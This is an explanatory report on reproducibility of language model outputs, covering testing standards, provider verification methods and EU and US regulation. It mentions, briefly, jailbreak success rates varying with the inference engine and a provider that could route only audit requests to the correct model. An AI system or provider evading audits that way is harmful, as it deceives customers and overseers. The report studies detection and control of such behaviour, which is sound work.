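Creative work needs no consistency standard, because someone who asks for a poem doesn't need the same poem tomorrow. Factual questions in a conversation call for semantic stability, which means the facts must stay the same even if the wording changes. A developer can test this by asking a fixed set of questions several times and comparing the facts in the answers.

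Reproducibility is harder to measure in long texts. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, gives no reproducibility figure for its summaries of company filings. Two runs never produced identical prose, and the claims came in a different order, so comparing them position by position was meaningless. Any measure of overlap would have needed an arbitrary threshold. One alternative is to list the facts that a good summary must contain and count how many runs include each one.

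Generated code also needs only semantic stability, because developers can test what it does. Once they accept a program, they keep it and don't have to generate it again. A company comparing two coding tools needs more than semantic stability. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for such evaluations, requires confidence intervals and a measure of stability, such as the standard deviation. It also requires the exact prompts, the date and time, the seed if the service supports one, and the model snapshot where applicable.

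### Software tests and agent failures

Many automated tests check only the code around a model, for example whether a program can read the model's answer. These tests can use stored answers instead of calling the model.

Tests of the prompt or the model must generate new answers, so bitwise determinism is worth some loss of performance. If a suite has 200 tests and each has a 0.5% chance of failing for no reason, 63% of runs will contain at least one false alarm. Developers soon learn to ignore these alarms. With repeatable inference, a changed answer means someone changed the prompt, the model or the server. A team that depends on a hosted model can instead run each test several times and require a minimum pass rate.

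If an agent deletes the wrong files, investigators need to know what it did and why. A complete record of the model's answers and the tools' results shows what it did, and such records can be cheap to store. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) comes with a 19.9-megabyte database of every model response. Anyone can recompute the paper's numbers from the stored outputs for free, whereas repeating the experiment on the live service would cost about $139.

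Finding out why an agent failed usually takes new runs. If the agent deleted files, for example, an investigator might remove one misleading search result and see whether it still deletes them. If identical runs can give different results, the investigator needs many runs with the search result and many without it. With bitwise determinism, the investigator can replay the original run up to the failure and then change one thing. This works only if the tools return their recorded results, the server has the same cache state, and the original run used the deterministic mode.

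### Benchmarks and safety tests

A benchmark score estimates how often a model is right, so distributional reproducibility is the appropriate standard. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* criticises evaluators for treating models as deterministic functions. Even a deterministic model's score needs error bars, because the questions are only a sample.

Evaluators also have to report the set-up, because it can affect a score far more than run-to-run noise does, and even a perfectly repeatable score can misrepresent the model. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which switching only the inference engine changed one reasoning model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 16.6 percentage points. In Verma's own tests with Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 0.08% to 93.18% when the limit on answer length was raised from eight tokens to 1,024. When Verma scored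 one set of stored answers with three different programs for extracting the final number, the results ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

A model's name may not identify which version an evaluator tested. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, mostly used names that point to whichever version is current. The services have since changed, so *HALLMARK* describes its results as dated snapshots that nobody can rerun exactly.

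Many evaluations also use a model as the judge. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to have a model rank ten candidates, and decided in advance that identical requests sent a day later had to agree at 0.99. Agreement over 100 pairs was 0.78, which ended the study. A follow-up found agreement of 0.805 within a day and 0.800 across days, so the delay was not the cause. Median agreement at four providers ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so switching providers would not have met the threshold either. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that the threshold was out of reach, which is why anyone setting a tolerance should measure the existing noise first.

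Safety testers also need distributional reproducibility, because they want to know how often a model gives a harmful answer. They should take many samples from the engine that users will get, and record the seeds where the service supports them. In the survey Verma cites, changing the engine shifted the jailbreak success rate by 8.9 points with identical weights.

### Data for research

Researchers increasingly use language models to turn text into numbers. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) describes finance studies that use them to extract unusual gains and losses from companies' annual reports, or to score how complex a business is. Researchers then put these numbers into a regression, often treating them as fixed measurements.

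In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) argue that each output is a draw from a distribution. They use models to classify the sentiment of corporate filings and examine how variation in the labels affects regressions that use them. They conclude that outputs generally cannot be reproduced exactly through a proprietary interface, even at temperature 0, and that reproducing them on a local machine still depends on the complete hardware and software stack.

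Random variation in a score has a predictable effect on a regression. If the score is the only explanatory variable, noise flattens the estimated slope:

expected slope = noise-free slope × V_b / (V_b + V_w / k)

V_b is the variance between items, V_w is the variance between repeated calls for the same item, and k is the number of calls averaged. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for a forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance lay between responses. If such forecasts were the explanatory variable, using one call would flatten the slope by about 4%, and using the mean of three, as the paper did, would flatten it by about 1.4%. If the score is the outcome instead, purely random noise makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it.

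Averaging can't remove an error that every run shares. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, warn that a perfectly stable measure can give the same wrong coefficient every time. In their tests on three datasets, the choice of measure could reverse the sign of a coefficient. Existing methods can correct the bias by comparing a subsample with expert labels, but they make the estimates less precise. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recover much of the lost precision by combining several open-weight models.

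They also point out that a few influential items can change labels and move the regression result even when overall accuracy stays steady. A researcher should therefore repeat the regression with each complete set of labels and report how much the coefficients vary. They count a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, even if individual labels differ.

Some researchers would prefer to require exact reproduction. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) argues that this would mean giving up the best models and some large projects, although the field has long accepted data that research assistants extract by hand. Assistants don't reproduce their own work exactly either. This is a good argument for accepting variation, but researchers should still measure it, which is much easier with a model than with an assistant.

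Exact reproduction is also possible for some projects. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had models classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence. On their own hardware at temperature 0, every label was reproducible. Through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosting companies, 26% to 92% of sentences always got the same label, depending on the model. For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within individual hosting companies, so choosing one company would not have solved the problem.

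Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for articles and for replication packages (the data and code that authors deposit with a journal), with guidance for authors and for the data editors who check the packages. If labels are draws, readers need to know how many draws each label is based on and how much the draws disagreed. Higton and colleagues recommend publishing the raw responses and the fullest available metadata, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want authors to disclose their code, prompts, codebooks, training data and trained models. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, offer a consensus checklist for that field. Raw responses are the most valuable item because they let others check the analysis when the model is no longer available.

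Repetition matters even more when a model carries out the analysis itself. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analyzed the same simulated data three times to decide whether returns were predictable. The three strongest models reached the same conclusion all three times for only 70% to 85% of the samples. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) recommends running such analyses several times independently and considering the whole distribution of results.

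### Checking which model a provider ran

Customers who rent an open-weight model have reason to check that they are getting it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists possible explanations, including legitimate software differences, undisclosed compression and a different model. The hardest provider to catch is one that recognises audit requests and sends only those to the right model.

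The simplest check is exact replay, in which a verifier reruns the request with the same weights and seed and looks for any difference in the output. If the provider uses batch-invariant kernels and the verifier has the same hardware and software, an honest provider should never fail. But few providers and verifiers have such closely matched set-ups, and without them an honest provider will often fail. Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to rerun the model, but one system took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, so proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

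*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows for small numerical differences. Its method, Token-DiFR, uses the seeded noise that many engines add to the logits when sampling. The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass and adds the same noise to the resulting logits. At each position, it compares the total for the provider's token with the highest total for any token.

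In the earlier sampling example, the support assistant's totals with the given seed were 3.60 for "escalate" and 2.31 for "look up order". The score is 0 if the provider returned "escalate" and 1.29 if it returned "look up order", which is much more than rounding normally explains. A score of 0.01 would suggest a harmless near-tie. Because the verifier always continues from the provider's own text, one harmless flip doesn't make the rest of the answer look wrong.

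More than 98% of tokens matched between honest set-ups. A compressed model also produces mostly the same tokens, so the verifier has to average scores over many tokens and compare the result with averages from trusted servers. The table shows how much output the check needs. AUC is the chance that a faulty batch of tokens scores worse than an honest one, and Karvonen and colleagues measured it with false positives limited to 1%.

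| Method | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights compressed to 4 bits | AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens |
| Token-DiFR | KV cache compressed to 8 bits | Reliable after about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights compressed to 4 bits | AUC above 0.999 with 2 tokens |

Activation-DiFR compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It needs far fewer tokens, but the provider has to save and send those records, and the method can't verify that the provider sampled the text properly.

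*IMMACULATE* (2026) tests each request separately, with an estimated false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000. It detected at least 1.3% of requests to a compressed model and more than 40% of those to a substituted one. Compression is rarely detected in a single request, so an auditor has to check many. If detections are independent, 229 checks give a 95% chance of catching a provider that uses a compressed model for every request, and a less than 0.3% chance of flagging an honest one. Six checks give the same chance of catching a provider that always substitutes the model. If the provider uses a compressed model for only a tenth of its requests, the auditor needs about 2,300 checks.

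The more variation a check tolerates, the fewer violations it can detect. On one mixture-of-experts model, Karvonen and colleagues found that Token-DiFR could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the verifier's set-up matched the provider's, but not when several GPU types were counted as honest. The difference between two honest engines on that model was also about as large as the difference caused by an 8-bit cache. A customer therefore has to decide which differences are acceptable before an audit can identify a violation.

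Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT. It already works on open models at temperature 0 without a seed, but a dishonest provider could run the model correctly at that setting and cheat at others. To audit ordinary traffic, the verifier needs to know the provider's sampling method and control the seed. Without a shared seed, a verifier can measure the average probability of the provider's tokens, but detecting faults such as compression this way takes roughly five to ten times as many samples. A provider can also defeat this test by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right.

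### Writing the requirement

A customer who asks for "deterministic output" has not said what can change. *Detent* (2026), which presents a serving system meant to combine batch invariance with near-normal speed, writes a request's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s the seed, M the model's code and weights, and D the deployment, including the engine and GPU. T is a set of choices the operator fixes before serving begins, and B is the batch state. The output y is batch-invariant if changing B never changes it. *Detent* counts a prefix-cache hit as part of B, while *CoRun*'s contract doesn't mention the cache, so a customer should specify which cache states the guarantee covers.

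The table sets out a possible requirement for a company that rents an open-weight model to test its support software.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Held fixed | Weights, identified by checksum; GPU type and number; engine and driver versions; number format; temperature; answer limit; seed |
| Cache | Any state, including empty |
| May vary | Other customers' requests, their arrival order, batch size and position in the batch |
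| Standard | Identical tokens and log-probabilities |
| Tolerance | No mismatches in the acceptance test, which must put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence |
| Records | Full request and response, seed, log-probabilities, time, and all versions, kept for one year |
| Changes | 30 days' notice, a new acceptance test, and access to the old version until the new one passes |

Each looser standard needs its own tolerance. For distributional reproducibility, the company could require that the share of messages sent to each department stay within two percentage points across runs on a fixed test set. For semantic stability, it could require that a message go to the same department in 99% of reruns, if a pilot shows this is achievable.

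The contract should also specify what happens after a failure. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a "kernel contract" for training and inference software that pairs its limits with an escalation policy. In the example, the contract could require the provider to investigate after one mismatch and let the company leave after a second.

### The acceptance test

The company first records reference answers to 300 different prompts, then replays each prompt under realistic load. As with the failure counts for hosted models, 300 independent trials without a mismatch put the mismatch rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. They don't show that the rate is zero, so any later mismatch still counts as a fault.

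A fairly good service can also fail the test. If the true mismatch rate is 0.1%, 26% of tests will have at least one mismatch. A customer who can accept that rate could use 473 replays and allow one mismatch. Passing would still put the rate below 1%, and the service would pass 92% of the time instead of 74%.

The calculation assumes independent trials, but replays run within the same few minutes are not independent if they share the same traffic. The company should spread the replays over several days, including the busiest hours, and mix in short and long requests from other users. It should also vary the prompts and make the answers as long as real ones, since longer answers are more likely to diverge.

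Replays on an idle server are a weak test of determinism because each request runs alone, or in the same small batch, every time. Even ordinary kernels can pass it, as they did in Patodiya's runs. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* reports that moving prompts from a batch of one to a batch of 50, as can happen under load, changed the model's top token for 1.0% of them.

A server with batch-invariant kernels still needs this test. Zhu and Zhang ran their ranking task on their own server with such kernels. Without concurrent load, the results were more stable than those from the hosted services. Concurrent load increased disagreement 8.4-fold, to about the level of the hosted services.

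Comparing log-probabilities as well as text makes the test more sensitive. The company can also place one unchanged input in batches of different sizes, as Bao and colleagues did. This makes it easier to trace a mismatch to the batch, while the load test covers combinations that nobody thought to try.

The table below uses figures from earlier sections where they exist, but a buyer should measure the slowdown on the model they plan to use.

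| Use | Standard | Test | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative work | None | None | None |
| Factual conversation | Semantic stability | Repeat fixed questions and compare the facts | A few extra calls per question |
| Code generation | Semantic stability | Run the program's tests | Little, since developers need the tests anyway |
| Automated tests of a prompt or model | Bitwise determinism | 300 replays under load | Typically 1.3 to 1.6 times the normal cost per token in SGLang; about a dollar for 500 answers run one at a time |
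| Investigating an agent's failure | Complete records, plus bitwise determinism for reruns | Replay a recorded run and compare every step | Storage, plus the slower mode for every run that might need investigation |
| Benchmark evaluation | Distributional reproducibility | Repeat the benchmark and compare question by question | Ten times the normal cost for ten runs |
| Safety testing | Distributional reproducibility, with recorded seeds | Sample each prompt many times on the engine users get | 300 calls per prompt to rule out a rate above 1% |
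| Research data | Distributional reproducibility | Repeat the labels and the regression, and compare a sample with expert labels | Three times the normal cost for three calls per item, plus the expert labels |

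## What laws and supervisors require

The main EU and US rules on AI in lending, medicine and the courts call for consistent performance, validation and records. They don't demand identical outputs, though a contract can. Some of the rules don't apply yet.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes. The European Commission's *Article 15* is the provision closest to a rule on repeatability. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

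"Those respects" are accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. On a natural reading, a system must maintain a steady level of performance, though its individual answers may vary. A credit model that is right on 95% of test cases in both March and September is consistently accurate, even if some applicants would get a different answer the second time.

A lawyer could base a stricter reading on the fourth paragraph, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. An answer that changes with server traffic is arguably an inconsistency, and a provider that could have installed batch-invariant kernels but didn't has arguably not made its system as resilient as possible. But the paragraph's examples of robustness measures are backup and fail-safe plans, which suggests that the drafters had breakdowns in mind. Nolte,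 Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

Harmonised standards, which translate the Act's duties into technical requirements, could settle the question. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, work on them was still under way when lawmakers approved changes to the Act in mid-2026, so providers had no harmonised test of repeatability. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives an international definition of robustness as maintaining a level of performance, which again doesn't require identical answers.

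The Act is more specific about records. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime, with traceability suited to its purpose. Other articles require providers and the organisations using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also write technical documentation before they sell the system, including their metrics and signed, dated test reports, and keep it for ten years. A provider could meet all of these duties without being able to regenerate any of the system's answers.

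None of these rules applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that control access to essential services, and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly.

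### Banking supervisors

For fifteen years, guidance known as SR 11-7 covered how US banks developed, validated and documented models. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as *Model Risk Management* (2026).

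The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. KPMG explains that supervisors can still criticise a bank when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law. A footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* leaves banks to choose controls for the excluded systems through their own governance. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to deal with the risks.

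The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin named after the US administration's new term for AI. It introduced a framework to help examiners assess how banks use generative AI and agents, including in credit decisions. The OCC (2026) advises that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure increase. A rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

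The OCC's supervisory framework treats nondeterminism as something for banks to manage. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), nondeterminism is one reason a bank may adapt the scope and frequency of its validation. Monitoring thresholds may also reflect a system's "expected variability", and monitoring may cover rare events as well as average performance. The law firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

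CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so unlike the US guidance, it doesn't exclude generative AI. But its principles cover governance, development, independent validation and ways to limit model risk, and don't require identical outputs either.

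### The financial drift study

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) write in *LLM Output Drift* that regulators demand proof that repeated runs produce identical outputs, but the official requirements they quote are less strict. The Financial Stability Board wants "consistent and traceable decision-making", and the US derivatives regulator wants "proper documentation of AI system outcomes". A bank could satisfy both with good records and stable decisions.

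Their experiment is still useful as a measurement. The two researchers, both at IBM, gave five models three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, writing database queries and drafting client summaries. They report 480 runs, 16 for each combination of model, task and temperature. The table shows the percentage of runs with identical text at temperature 0.

| Model | Questions about filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
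|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3 | 100 | 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen's rate on the filing questions fell to 56.3%, while its queries and summaries stayed identical.

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models with seven or eight billion parameters for regulated work, because nondeterminism at larger scales is "an emergent property of model architecture". Other evidence contradicts that explanation. Batch-invariant kernels removed the variation in the Feynman test on Qwen3-235B, which is almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B, and vLLM's developers have tested their own batch-invariant kernels on GPT-OSS-120B. Khatchadourian and Franco compared five models as their hosts served them, so their study can't separate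 the effect of size from that of the serving software.

The perfect scores are also uncertain, because 16 matches out of 16 give a 95% confidence interval that reaches down to 80.6%. In a later study, *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran a local Qwen2.5-7B eight times per case at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The model's recorded decision changed between runs on three of 50 data-handling cases.

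The 2025 study mainly measured changes in wording. Under its strictest measure, a summary failed whether it changed one adjective or a figure, although the researchers also tracked changes in numbers and citations. They used credit assessment as an example of a decision that must be reproducible, but none of their three tasks was a credit decision.

### Medical devices and court evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already treats variation in test results as something to measure. Its labelling rule for laboratory diagnostics calls for information on precision, where appropriate, as well as accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Precision includes repeatability, which is how closely results agree under the same conditions, and reproducibility, which is how closely they agree when the operator, site or instrument changes. A blood test that gives 5.0 and then 5.1 for the same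 sample may be precise enough for its purpose, although it would fail a standard that required bit-for-bit identical results.

This works for AI software that reports a number, such as a tumour's size on a scan. It is harder to apply to a generative model that writes a paragraph, because someone has to decide which differences matter to the patient. In November 2024, the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale, manage their risks and monitor them afterwards. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommended testing on data kept separate from the training data and reporting results for relevant groups of patients. Neither the consultation nor the draft guidance legally required devices to produce identical outputs.

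US courts also focus on reliability. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can authenticate a system's output by showing that the system "produces an accurate result". A proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the usual procedure, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

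Repeatability would still matter under such a rule, because a judge would have good reason to doubt the method if the opposing side reran the same prompt and got the opposite conclusion. But a system that always gave the same conclusion could still fail the test if its method were unsound.

### A lender that has to explain a refusal

Suppose a US lender has a language model read each loan application and recommend a decision. In March, the model recommends refusing an applicant and writes that debt payments take up 46% of the applicant's income. A loan officer agrees, and the lender refuses the loan. A year later, the applicant complains.

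US lending law entitles a rejected applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which sets this out, also requires the lender to keep the application and any recorded information used to evaluate it, generally for 25 months for a consumer loan. This information plausibly includes the model's recommendation. According to RiskTemplate's *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026), guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires the reasons to be specific and accurate however complex the model is.

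The stored recommendation shows what the loan officer read in March, and a new one can't replace it. If the model now recommends approval, that doesn't change why the officer refused the loan. Identical text would only confirm what the original record already showed.

The record has to be accurate, though. In Khatchadourian's agent study, some logs gave the temperature as 0 when the request to Anthropic had left the setting out. The software also filled in a default when it couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, and the logs didn't distinguish these defaults from real decisions. A lender whose software had the same fault might record "refuse" for an applicant when the software had failed to read the model's answer.

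If the model is an agent that looks things up, the lender should also keep each tool call and its result, because comparing only the decisions can miss most of the variation between runs. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, Claude Sonnet 4 returned the decision to quarantine a faulty trade record in all three runs, but called the tool that alerts a human in only one. Across all 50 data-handling cases, its decision was the same in every run for 84% of cases, while its sequence of tool calls was the same for only 26%.

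A stored answer also doesn't prove that the model's stated reason led to its recommendation. The lender can check by lowering the debt figure from 46% to 36% and leaving everything else unchanged. If the model still recommends refusal, the stated reason looks doubtful. As with any change to a prompt, this comparison takes many runs of each version unless inference is repeatable, in which case one run of each is enough.

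Repeated runs might also reveal a worse problem, which is that the refusal depended partly on chance. Suppose the model recommends refusing the original application in 60 of 100 runs. The debt figure was 46% in the other 40 runs too, so it can't fully explain the refusal. An accurate explanation would have to include chance, and it's hard to see how a lender could give that as a specific reason. Repeatable kernels with a fixed seed would hide the problem without removing it, because another seed might still produce a different recommendation for this borderline applicant.

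The table compares how the original record and the ability to regenerate the answer help meet each duty. The AI Act duties would apply to a similar lender in the EU.

| Duty | Applies in December 2026 | Original inputs and output | Ability to regenerate the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give specific, accurate reasons (Regulation B) | Yes | Show the reasons the officer read | Helps check whether they drove the recommendation |
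| Keep the information used in the decision (Regulation B) | Yes | Satisfy it for the model's part | Doesn't satisfy it |
| Log events automatically (AI Act, Article 12) | No, from December 2027 | Satisfy part of it if the system records them automatically | Doesn't satisfy it |
| Perform consistently in accuracy (AI Act, Article 15) | No, from December 2027 | Let the lender track accuracy over time | Makes tests easier to compare, but doesn't satisfy it |

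### Should the law require identical outputs?

Khatchadourian and Franco call reproducibility "non-negotiable" for credit assessments, because a bank should be able to show that it makes identical decisions for identical customer profiles. There is a case for making the lender responsible, because it can find out that another answer was possible, while the applicant sees only one and can't.

A legal requirement for determinism would also make records harder to falsify. An examiner who receives a stored answer has to trust that the lender didn't edit it, or run the model several times and keep the answer it preferred. If the system were bitwise deterministic, the examiner could rerun the recorded request and compare the result with the stored answer. The law would also have to control how the lender chooses the seed, perhaps by requiring it to be derived from the application number. Otherwise,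 the lender could try different seeds until it got the answer it wanted.

The main objection is that an answer can be repeatable and still be wrong or unfair. A model that refused every applicant from one neighbourhood would pass a test of determinism. Khatchadourian and Franco accept that they measure "repeatability, not correctness". Identical profiles are also rare, since names, addresses and dates differ. Unfair treatment usually involves applicants who are similar but not identical, so a test for it has to change a detail such as the name and check whether the decision changes.

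Requiring deterministic outputs could also make decisions less accurate if it pushed lenders towards weaker models. In an invented example with 10,000 applications, a small deterministic model gets 8% wrong, while a larger hosted model gets 5% wrong and would change its answer on 1% if asked again. Choosing the small model would avoid 100 unstable decisions but add 300 wrong ones. In principle, lenders could avoid this trade-off by running large open-weight models deterministically, but they would have to give up hosted models such as GPT and Claude.

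Lenders would also have to preserve the whole system for as long as someone might question a decision. To regenerate an answer after 25 months, a lender needs the same weights, software and type of GPU, but providers can retire hosted models much sooner.

A narrower rule could require lenders to measure how often a recommendation changes when they repeat it, and to have a person review the unstable cases. Khatchadourian and Franco themselves recommend requiring several runs to agree before a high-stakes decision goes ahead. If a model would refuse an applicant in 90% of runs, three independent runs agree with probability

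0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73

so a person would review that application 27% of the time. If the model would refuse in 60% of runs, the figure rises to 72%, which puts human attention on the applicants whose outcome depends most on chance. This triples the number of model calls, but it works with hosted models that guarantee nothing. On a deterministic system, each run would need a different seed.
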